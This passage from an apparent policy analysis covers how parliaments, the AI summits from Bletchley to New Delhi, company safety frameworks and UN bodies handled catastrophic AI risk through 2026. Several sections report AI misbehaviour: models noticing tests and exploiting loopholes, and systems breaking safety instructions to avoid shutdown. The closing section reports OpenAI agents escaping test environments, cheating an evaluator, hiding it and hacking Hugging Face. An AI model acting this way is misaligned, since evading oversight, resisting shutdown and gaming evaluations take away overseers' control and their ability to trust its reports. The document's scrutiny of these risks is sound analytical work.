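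The largest study, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), examined what politicians in 33 national parliaments say about AI and work. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches made between January 2023 and April 2026, mostly from debates of the full lower house. They used keyword lists in many languages to find 19,411 potentially relevant speeches. A language model, without information about the speaker's party or the hypotheses, then identified 5,317 that connected AI to work. The model agreed with a human coder about relevance on 97.8% of 538 speeches. It agreed with a second coder on 85.8% of 190 speeches chosen to be difficult.

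Speeches that might concern AI rose from 1.06% of the total in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. When politicians connected AI to work and proposed a response, they mostly wanted more of it:

| Response | Share of all responses mentioned |
|---|---|
| Enabling adoption and investing in AI | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting AI | 21.8% |
| Training workers | 20.6% |
| Compensating people who lose out | 2.3% |

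Opinions varied by party. Of the radical-left politicians' speeches that expressed a clear view of what AI means for work, roughly nine in ten described a threat. Those by conservatives, liberals, Christian democrats and the radical right mostly described an opportunity. Governing parties were also more favourable to AI than opposition parties, even after Chueri and Törnberg allowed for ideology, country and year.

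Chueri and Törnberg selected speeches about work, which are likely to mention jobs and investment, so their results may overstate how much growth dominates national debates. If a legislator had warned that AI might kill everyone and said nothing about employment, the speech should have been among the 14,094 candidates that the study set aside. Those would be an obvious place to look for such warnings, but they also include speeches about other uses of AI and some that the keywords caught by mistake, so the number of warnings among them is unknown.

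The study also mostly leaves out upper houses and committees, where members often discuss technical subjects at greater length. Floor debates in the lower house may therefore understate how much legislators think about rare risks.

Two related studies looked at the stories politicians tell about AI. In *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments*, Goldmann hand-coded about 1,400 narratives from 18 European Parliament documents and 25 from the German Bundestag. Her preliminary finding is that both parliaments rely mainly on "stories of control", in which AI creates problems but policy can manage them. In the European Parliament, the next most common stories were about things getting better, while in the Bundestag they were about things getting worse.

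According to CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the European Parliament's stories about AI hardly changed between 2020 and 2024, even after ChatGPT appeared. This is compatible with the steep rise that Suter and colleagues found, because politicians can talk far more about a subject while telling the same stories about it. Confidence that policy can manage AI doesn't rule out fear of extinction either, since a legislator may believe that the danger is real and that a good law would prevent it. Neither of Goldmann's studies reports how many legislators held both beliefs.

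### Eleven Swedish articles

Only one of these studies has a category for existential risk, and it covers newspapers rather than parliament. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the debate and opinion sections of Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to 25 October 2023. They found 318 articles that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three academics divided the articles between them and classified each as no risk, short-term risk or long-term risk. An article counted as short-term or long-term risk only if the risk was part of its core argument.

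Thirty-two articles had no such argument, 31 were about short-term risks such as unreliable face recognition, and 11 were about long-term risks. "Long-term" covered both existential threats and hypothetical scenarios, so fewer than 11 articles may have argued about existential risk.

Academics alone wrote eight of the 11, and teams of academics and people in industry wrote two more. One mathematician wrote four. None was by a politician or a computer scientist, although computer scientists were the most common academic authors in the sample.

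The articles are too few to show that Swedish politicians avoided the subject. Bruinsma and colleagues count 14 articles by politicians, although their breakdown by type of risk adds up to only 12. Politicians wrote none of the 11 long-term articles, but there was roughly a one-in-ten chance of that even if those 11 had been scattered at random among all 74. The sample also ends a week before the Bletchley summit and almost three years before the incidents that dominated debate in 2026.

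The study does give a reason to consider who is speaking as well as where. Academics raised different risks from politicians, even though all these articles appeared in the same kind of newspaper section.

### Capacity or safety

Better evidence on that question comes from the UN, which received more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals in every region before its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with the skills, equipment and institutions that countries need for AI) first. Most other groups ranked safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that more than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

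This comparison is useful because everyone contributed to the same process during the same months. If the UN setting by itself made people emphasise safety, governments should have put it first too. They didn't, which suggests that the speaker may matter more than the setting.

The ranking shows what came first but not by how much, so governments might have placed safety a very close second. "Safety" presumably includes protecting children from harmful chatbots as well as preventing loss of control. People and organisations also chose whether to write, and those who cared most about safety may have been most likely to write.

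Governments that put capacity first may care just as much about danger. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, argue that countries need trained regulators, auditors and testing tools before they can make AI safe. But they also write that policymakers in their region, Asia and the Pacific, are so busy keeping up with foreign technology that discussion of catastrophic and existential risk has barely advanced. Some governments may therefore want capacity for safety and others mainly for growth, and the ranking doesn't distinguish between them.

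The forum still matters, because its organisers decide whom to invite. The Security Council's meeting in September 2026 was its first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Bengio and Amodei both spoke there. Normally, only legislators and ministers speak in a full parliamentary debate. If the UN sounds more worried than a parliament, that may be partly because it invited scientists and company heads who were already worried. Bengio and Amodei might sound just as alarmed in front of a parliamentary committee.

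### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Politicians who accept that AI could be catastrophic may still avoid the subject for fear of neglecting harms that are already happening. That objection became prominent in 2023, when existential risk came up in the White House, in 10 Downing Street and in a speech at the European Parliament, all before the Bletchley summit. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that Nature's editors told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later, the Washington Post published a similarly dismissive article about students' fear of an AI apocalypse. The discussions in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament are also a small counterexample to the idea that only international forums will listen to such warnings.

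Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the experiments between February and June 2024. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real ones in a uniform style. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could cause, and in the later experiments also how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

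Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they tested. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, these ratings should have fallen.

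The only real hint of distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, did not repeat the result. Its estimate was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

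So there is little evidence that warnings of extinction make the public forget about bias or fraud. But while a person can easily worry about two things at once, a parliament with one afternoon for AI has to divide its time, and an institute with a fixed budget has to divide its money. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions soon after people read a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. To test whether existential risk crowds out other subjects in politics, researchers could use the parliamentary transcripts to check whether legislators spent less time on present harms when they spent more on extinction.

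### What a fair comparison would need

The UN and parliamentary figures are counted differently, so they don't show that AI worries diplomats more than legislators. About two thirds of speakers at the General Assembly raised AI, compared with under 2% of parliamentary speeches. But at the UN, a country is counted if its representative mentions AI once in a speech about the state of the world. Chueri and Törnberg count every speech, and most parliamentary speeches are about a single bill or question. They found an average of almost 600 possible AI speeches per parliament, so all 33 parliaments would very probably score 100% under the UN's method.

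A better measure would be the share of each forum's speeches about AI that warn of existential risk. This would control for how often each forum discusses AI.

The researchers would also have to apply the same coding rules everywhere, recording which harm each speaker described, whether the speaker believed the warning, and what the speaker wanted done. Trump's speech would then count as a rejection, and Amodei's warning to the Security Council would count as existential.

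Counts of rare warnings need especially careful checking. Suppose ten of every thousand speeches about AI warn of extinction. A language model that misclassifies 2% of them would make about 20 mistakes, twice the number of real warnings. A person would have to read every speech the model flagged, and a sample of the rest to estimate how many warnings it missed.

Chueri and Törnberg's transcripts stop in April 2026. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked the platform Hugging Face, and the General Assembly met two months later. Anyone who compared the two sets of speeches might therefore mistake the effect of the incident for an effect of the forum. Parliamentary debates from September 2026 would be a much better match for the General Assembly speeches.

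Finally, the comparison should follow the same people from one forum to another, because the speakers differ. Only government representatives speak for countries in the general debate, while parliaments include opposition parties, which tend to be more critical of AI, at least on jobs. The leaders who signed the September call for control of frontier models would be a good group to start with. If they warned of catastrophe in New York but talked only about startups in their own parliaments, the forum would explain the difference. The speaker would matter more if they gave the same warning in both places and their ministers and opponents gave it in neither.

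## How the AI summits treated catastrophic risk, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summit declarations make it easier than speeches do to track the same governments over time. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Park declaration in November 2023, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. At Bletchley these governments warned of catastrophic harm, but the New Delhi declaration doesn't mention risk of any kind. This is some evidence against the idea that warnings of catastrophe are taken seriously at international meetings but not at home, because by 2026 the summits had come to resemble a national debate about growth.

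### Four summits, six texts

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments wrote that "substantial risks" might come from deliberate misuse of frontier models or from unintended "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might not do what people want. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration also contains the only use of "catastrophic" in any of the summit declarations. The phrase "issues of control" is vague and could cover both a chatbot that ignores an instruction and a system that nobody can switch off.

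The Bletchley Declaration committed its signatories to very little, and the only promise an outsider could easily have checked was to meet again in 2024. The signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, to build their own policies in light of those risks, and to support an international network of safety research. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they would measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

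The governments met again in Seoul, where Britain and South Korea shared the chair. The summit produced three government texts, all in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration that described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, with an annex on safety science. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, which is the most specific text about catastrophe that governments have written at any of the summits.

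The ministers preferred the word "severe" to "catastrophic". They wrote that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to people making chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of models that could evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without permission. This describes how loss of control might begin much more clearly than the Bletchley text does.

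The governments also agreed to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless mitigated. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France in February 2025. This was only an "ambition", but the deadline made it possible to check whether they had met it.

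The Paris statement does not mention catastrophic risk. The 58 countries that signed it, together with the EU and the African Union Commission, praised the first two summits for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. The only risk they promised to keep addressing was AI's risk to the integrity of information (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They planned a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network to study AI's effects on jobs. They also reaffirmed their commitment to start the UN's dialogue on AI governance and its scientific panel.

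At New Delhi, governments came closest to addressing catastrophic risk in a short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI". They noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the importance of voluntary measures led by industry (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the full text, and the rest of the text is about affordable access to AI, skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth.

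The table shows how often four words appear in the body of each text. The counts include plurals, compounds such as "risk-based" and "pro-innovation", and words in subheadings, but exclude document titles and lists of signatories.

| Text | Endorsed by | Risk | Safety | Catastrophic | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 18 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
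| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 4 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Seoul annex on safety science | The same | 1 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | 22 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

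CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and the United States, correctly states that the New Delhi declaration uses neither "risk" nor "safety". The word "safe" doesn't appear either. Governments had settled this before the summit. EU officials circulated a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), on 10 February, nine days before the summit adopted the text. The draft is almost identical to the final version and already lacks "risk" and "safety", so if anyone removed those words, they did so before it was circulated.

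The word "catastrophic" disappeared in Seoul even though governments became more precise about catastrophe there, so counting that word alone is a bad way to measure how they treated the risk. Mentions of "innovation" rose only from two at Bletchley to four at New Delhi, in a somewhat shorter text. Governments had always talked about the benefits of AI, but by 2026 they had stopped discussing the danger alongside them.

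Counts of the New Delhi declaration's endorsers differ mainly because they date from different days and some combine countries with organisations. On 21 February, Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations, while News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave the same total, 88. By 26 February, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives an undated figure of 91 countries and organisations from the Indian government's press office. The foreign ministry's list has since reached 92: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

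### The companies' promise to stop

The most demanding promise of the whole series came from companies. In Seoul, 16 developers agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu. Each company undertook to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, as appropriate, before and during training;
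2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and give examples;
3. explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, including how it would protect unreleased models from theft;
4. not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them.

The companies were to publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined a few days before the summit opened, bringing the total to 20.

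The fourth undertaking covers development as well as release, so it applies to models that a company uses only for its own research. As written, it is close to what people who fear loss of control have asked for.

The weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds. Suppose one company considers a risk intolerable if a model gives a beginner substantial help with a known pathogen, and another only if the model enables a beginner to make a new pathogen without any other help. The first company might have to stop while the second could sell the same model, and both would have met their commitments. The companies also reserved the right to change their approaches, as long as they explained the changes publicly.

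Anthropic used that freedom in February 2026. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. The reasoning is the same as in the two-country game. Because Anthropic explained the change publicly, it could argue that it had followed the letter of the Seoul text. But a promise to stop is of little use if the company can withdraw it when stopping becomes expensive. The policy director of METR, a group that tests AI models, warned that without fixed thresholds the risk could rise gradually and never reach a point that forces anyone to act.

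#### Who published a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 of the 20 signatories as having published a framework by December 2025. Six had published nothing: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. People who say that eight of the 20 broke the promise, as Zhang and colleagues do, are counting IBM and Samsung. That seems fair, since the promise was about severe risks from frontier models.

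None of the three Chinese signatories had complied. In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers signed a separate pledge to assess their models before release. Zhang and colleagues also cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

Twelve out of twenty is better than nothing, and the deadline probably had some effect. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced more than half of these frameworks in 2025, the year they were due. Others would have existed anyway. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, before any of the summits.

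The frameworks are often vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared all 12 against 65 criteria, many of them taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores were low. They acknowledge that this may be natural in such a young field, but they found the commitments too loose to predict what a company would decide, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. By that standard, many of the frameworks do not amount to a specific commitment, even where the company met the deadline.

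The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) brings part of the record up to June 2026. The institute campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, so it is a severe judge. It graded seven of the Seoul signatories:

| Company | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | C− | F |
| xAI | D | F |
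| Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu) | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The first five companies in the table had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. The Future of Life Institute complains that these "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who decides. The grades for Z.ai and Mistral suggest little progress, but they measure quality and don't prove that either company still had no framework. The index doesn't cover the other six laggards, so eight of twenty remains the last complete count.

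Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the same index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable. That seems right about the promise to stop, but the duty to publish a framework has held up better, partly because some legislatures have since written it into law.

#### The New Delhi commitments

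In New Delhi, companies made two new promises, which India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced as the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The first was to publish anonymous, aggregated information about how people use their systems, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The second was to strengthen tests of how well models work in different languages and cultural settings, according to IAPP's *Notes from Asia-Pacific region*.

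Fortune calls the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments safety commitments, but they set no thresholds and specify no circumstances in which a company would hold a model back. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) reports that the minister presented the usage data as useful for jobs policy.

*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak et al., 2026) describes the commitment on languages as a hard-won result of years of research and advocacy. The commitment is also relevant to catastrophic risk. If a developer tests mainly in English, a model might refuse to help with a weapon in English but give that help in a language nobody checked. Multilingual testing could find that gap, although a company can meet the commitment without looking for it.

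### A report that outlasted the agenda

The summits' most durable product has been the *International AI Safety Report*. In late 2023, a minister told the UK Parliament that Bengio would lead the report, then called the "State of the Science" report, and that it would help build a shared understanding of frontier AI's capabilities and risks. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, where ministers asked for a full version in time for the Paris summit. A second edition followed in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit.

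More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and a panel nominated by over 30 governments and international organisations advised them. The report summarises evidence and doesn't recommend policies. The lack of recommendations probably helps explain why the report has survived, since a government can support it without accepting any particular rule, but it also means that nobody has to act on the findings.

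The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the systems of early 2026 lacked the abilities needed to escape human control in a lasting way, but were getting better at some of them, such as working for long periods without supervision. Experts disagreed widely about how likely a lasting loss of control was. The report also found that models had become more likely to notice when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a developer might miss a dangerous ability before release. The escape of OpenAI's agents five months later made the warning about improving abilities look well founded.

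Shorter updates to the International AI Safety Report appear between editions. The November 2025 update noted that most company frameworks deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by models. It cited research showing that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on labelling AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft. Weak protection of weights matters for catastrophic risk because a developer cannot enforce its safeguards on a stolen model.

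Governments continued to support the report, which the first summit created, after catastrophic risk disappeared from the summits' agreed texts. Ministers in Seoul had welcomed the report twice, but the Paris and New Delhi declarations don't mention it.

### Why the warnings disappeared

The host's interests are the most obvious explanation for the change of subject. A host chooses the theme, invites the guests and normally prepares the draft. Britain called its meeting a safety summit and, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), convened it to identify the next steps for safe frontier AI. France called its own an action summit, and India chose "impact". India had endorsed both the Bletchley text and the Seoul ministers' statement, and it could still hold the same view of the danger while caring more about cheap computing power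 and systems that work for its own population.

This explains the change of subject well, but not why 26 governments dropped a warning they had already agreed to. Perhaps few of them had ever believed it strongly. Refusing to sign would also have offended India over a sentence with no legal force, and a government that was still worried could work on the problem elsewhere.

The summits grew from 28 countries to 90, and most of the newcomers have no frontier developer. The written submissions to the UN showed that governments tend to put capacity before safety. But a large group of countries can still agree to mention safety. In March 2024 the whole UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution with "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in its title, which the leaders in Seoul noted with approval. Talk of severe risks had also already disappeared by the Paris summit, which involved far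 fewer countries than New Delhi.

#### What Washington would sign

The change of government in the United States is a popular explanation, and the order of events seems to support it. The Biden administration endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts. President Trump took office in January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, where the United States refused to sign. The United States signed in New Delhi a year later, still under Trump.

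The Paris statement does not mention catastrophe, so Washington must have objected to something else in it. Its signatories endorsed the UN's new dialogue and panel, called for coordination of international governance, and mentioned human rights, gender equality, sustainability and the danger of market concentration. None of that is in the New Delhi declaration, where governments promised to respect national sovereignty and described nearly everything as voluntary. The pattern fits a government that dislikes international governance, and Kratsios expressed that dislike to the New Delhi audience.

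It doesn't show that the United States would have accepted a warning of catastrophe. The word "safety" appeared four times in the first text and not at all in the second, which may have helped secure the US signature. Diplomacy may have helped too, since Fortune describes relations between India and the United States as warming significantly after a quarrel over Russian oil. The two summits differed in so many ways that one refusal and one signature can rule out the simplest explanation but can't establish another.

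Britain also refused to sign in Paris and then signed in New Delhi, but its reasons are harder to understand. CEPA reports that the two countries refused in Paris because they thought the statement would slow innovation and did too little on security. A government that found the Paris text weak on security had no reason to prefer New Delhi's, which has only one passage on the subject. Britain may have cared more about innovation, or about staying close to Washington. China's presence clearly wasn't decisive for either country. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris against cooperating with China, which signed there, but both countries signed the New Delhi declaration, which China also endorsed.

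#### Money and doubt

Investment deals became a larger part of each successive summit. France announced €109 billion for AI at the Paris meeting, which CEPA describes as a contest over who could fund computing power. Fortune's headline about New Delhi mentioned a $200 billion boost. Hosts and other governments competing for data-centre investment have a motive to avoid talk of disaster.

Governments have managed to address investment and catastrophic risk together, though. At Bletchley they cited accelerating investment as a reason to study the risks urgently. In Seoul the ministers used the same statement to promise startups easier access to AI resources and to describe models that deceive people and copy themselves. The prospect of investment probably strengthened the hosts' preference for other topics, but the two explanations are hard to separate because the hosts were also the ones seeking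 investment.

Some people welcomed the change because they doubted the risk. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes New Delhi as a decisive move from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. Officials may privately have agreed, especially after two years without a disaster. But two years is weak evidence about a rare catastrophe, and the scientists whom governments had asked to review the risk did not tell them that it had gone away. Loss of control also reached the Security Council seven months after New Delhi, which would be strange if governments had concluded that the danger was imaginary.

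The hosts' priorities therefore explain most of the shift, though it helped that the other participants had little to lose by going along. The American change explains more about the emphasis on voluntary measures and sovereignty than about the missing warning. Concern about catastrophic risk was well received at the summits in 2023 and 2024 and poorly received in 2025 and 2026. The international setting didn't protect it from the arguments about growth that supposedly belong to national politics.

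### Whom the two agendas served

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, has criticised both the safety agenda and the growth agenda for serving industry. The criticism has some merit. In Seoul, governments announced commitments under which companies would choose their own thresholds, and in New Delhi they praised industry-led measures. Talk of extraordinary future powers can also make a company's product sound more valuable and draw attention away from how the company treats workers or uses people's data today.

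The criticism goes too far if it treats the two agendas as equally convenient for industry. Publishing usage statistics costs almost nothing, while a binding promise not to develop a dangerous model would be very expensive for a company, which is presumably why Anthropic gave up its version. The safety agenda served industry mainly because governments left enforcement to companies when governments could have done it themselves.

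Others think the original agenda was too narrow and that widening it was a correction. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) study traces how the summits gradually broadened their focus beyond the existential risks of frontier systems. This had advantages. Only three African countries endorsed the Bletchley text, compared with twelve at New Delhi, and farmers whose languages no AI model supports could reasonably object to a summit devoted to hypothetical risks such as pathogens.

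Bletchley was broader than its reputation suggests, however. The governments there also wrote about bias, privacy, fairness and the digital divide, and they never used the word "existential". More importantly, the Seoul ministers' statement covered safety, innovation and inclusivity in detail, each under its own heading. It is the best evidence that the summits could have added subjects without dropping catastrophic risk, and it makes New Delhi's omission of that risk harder to defend as a correction to a narrow agenda.

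### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and CEPA reports that the United Arab Emirates will be the partner for 2028. CEPA expects countries that can offer computing power, training and finance to shape the agenda, though it wrote this before the incidents of summer 2026. Switzerland endorsed the Bletchley declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement and both later texts, so it is hard to tell from its record what it will want.

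If the warnings were dropped because so many countries attended, a Geneva summit of 90 countries would probably leave them out again. If the host matters most, a Swiss draft could restore them, perhaps starting with the thresholds that ministers meant to propose in time for the Paris summit. It is unclear whether the United States would sign such a draft, since it was not offered one in Paris or New Delhi.

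## The United Nations and smaller coalitions of states

Seven months after governments left risk out of the New Delhi declaration, catastrophic risk returned to international politics, partly through the UN and partly through small groups of willing governments. On 21 September, as heads of government gathered in New York for the General Assembly, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The UN's scientific panel on AI released a brief on loss of control the same day.

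### Vetoes, omissions and bills

The UN prefers texts that all 193 members can accept. Suppose each member independently has a 1% chance of objecting to a sentence. The chance that nobody objects is about 14%, compared with about 82% in a group of 20 countries. A group that picks its own members can raise its chance further by not inviting likely objectors. Real governments often object together, so the UN's chances are better than 14%, but a blunt sentence about catastrophe will still pass more easily in a coalition.

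The General Assembly also decides by vote, but it can only make recommendations. The Security Council can bind every member, but the United States and China are among the five countries with a veto, so the Council can't order either country to restrain its developers.

A coalition can avoid the Security Council veto by leaving out the countries that hold it, but it then has no authority over the governments that host most frontier developers.

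The UN has made agreement easier by leaving out military AI. The General Assembly limited its scientific panel to civilian uses, and the organisers of the UN's November summit in Barbados kept military uses off the agenda. Governments would probably have agreed on much less if they had included weapons.

The UN and smaller coalitions also differ in funding. According to a United Nations transcript, Guterres opened the July launch of the panel's first report by discussing the UN's budget. Members often fail to pay their full contributions, and the UN had been obliged to "return" unspent money it had never received. The General Assembly had changed this rule, on a trial basis, only the day before the launch. New UN work on AI therefore relies heavily on donors. A coalition that only publishes a text needs almost no budget, and if anyone acts on the text, developers will bear most of the cost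 of testing models.

### From the Global Digital Compact to a panel of 40

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 and promised to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments on AI, which outsiders could check. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 and appointed the panel's members in February 2026.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each, and Russia, Iran and Israel have one each. Members serve as individuals. A UN secretariat helps with administration but doesn't direct the science, and neither the UN nor its member states can edit the findings.

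In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It first gives examples of misuse, such as novices using AI for cyberattacks or biotechnology. It also reports that developers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that some systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. Like the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Panel warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

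Later in the report, the Panel writes that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act. It also cites a report that AI developers use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress and make systems harder to control.

These warnings make up a small part of the report. In the executive summary they take up one paragraph of about a dozen, and the others cover jobs, languages, deepfakes, children, computing power and the benefits of AI. The summary does not mention extinction. The report is good evidence that catastrophic risk is on the UN's agenda, but not that it is the UN's top priority.

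#### Informing without prescribing

The General Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it. At the launch, a reporter asked why the Panel hadn't recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role.

He gave the philosophical reason that facts and preferences are different, and that people distort the facts when they mix the two. He pointed to the political wrangling over summaries by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. No government can strike a sentence from the AI panel's report in this way. But because no government has approved the report's text, ministers can more easily dismiss its findings.

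The rule affects the Panel's wording, though the Panel doesn't follow it perfectly. Its members list "promising approaches" and write that a proposed UN fund "may help". But they also write that action is needed on AI agents and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, which are effectively recommendations. It would be hard to avoid recommendations entirely, because a scientist who reports that nobody independently checks the most capable models comes close to recommending such checks.

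Consensus also pulls the wording towards the middle. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation. This is only partly convincing, because forty people who have to agree will drop some alarming claims but may also drop some reassuring ones, so the danger needn't be greater than the report implies. Ressa also called the report the minimum on which all members agree, although its disclaimer allows members to disagree with individual points.

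The co-chairs speak more strongly in their own names. In a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Ressa said that the risks "to our species" were too high. Quoting these remarks as the Panel's findings would overstate what its 40 members agreed on.

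An AFP reporter raised a more basic objection at the launch. The climate panel spent decades describing a problem without telling governments what to do, and the reporter thought this hadn't worked. Bengio answered that the UN had given the political job to a separate body, the Global Dialogue. How well this answers the objection depends on how well the Dialogue can do that job.

### The September brief on loss of control

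*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief of 21 September, describes an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. During cybersecurity training and tests between May and July 2026, the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps, according to the brief's web summary.

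The Panel distinguishes this from an ordinary malfunction. A system that makes random mistakes should make fewer of them as it becomes more capable. But if a system pursues a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions, greater capability can make things worse, because the system finds better ways to reach that goal. The brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, describes the goal as cheating on the evaluation and going to great lengths to conceal the evidence. The system escaped onto the internet as a step towards that goal.

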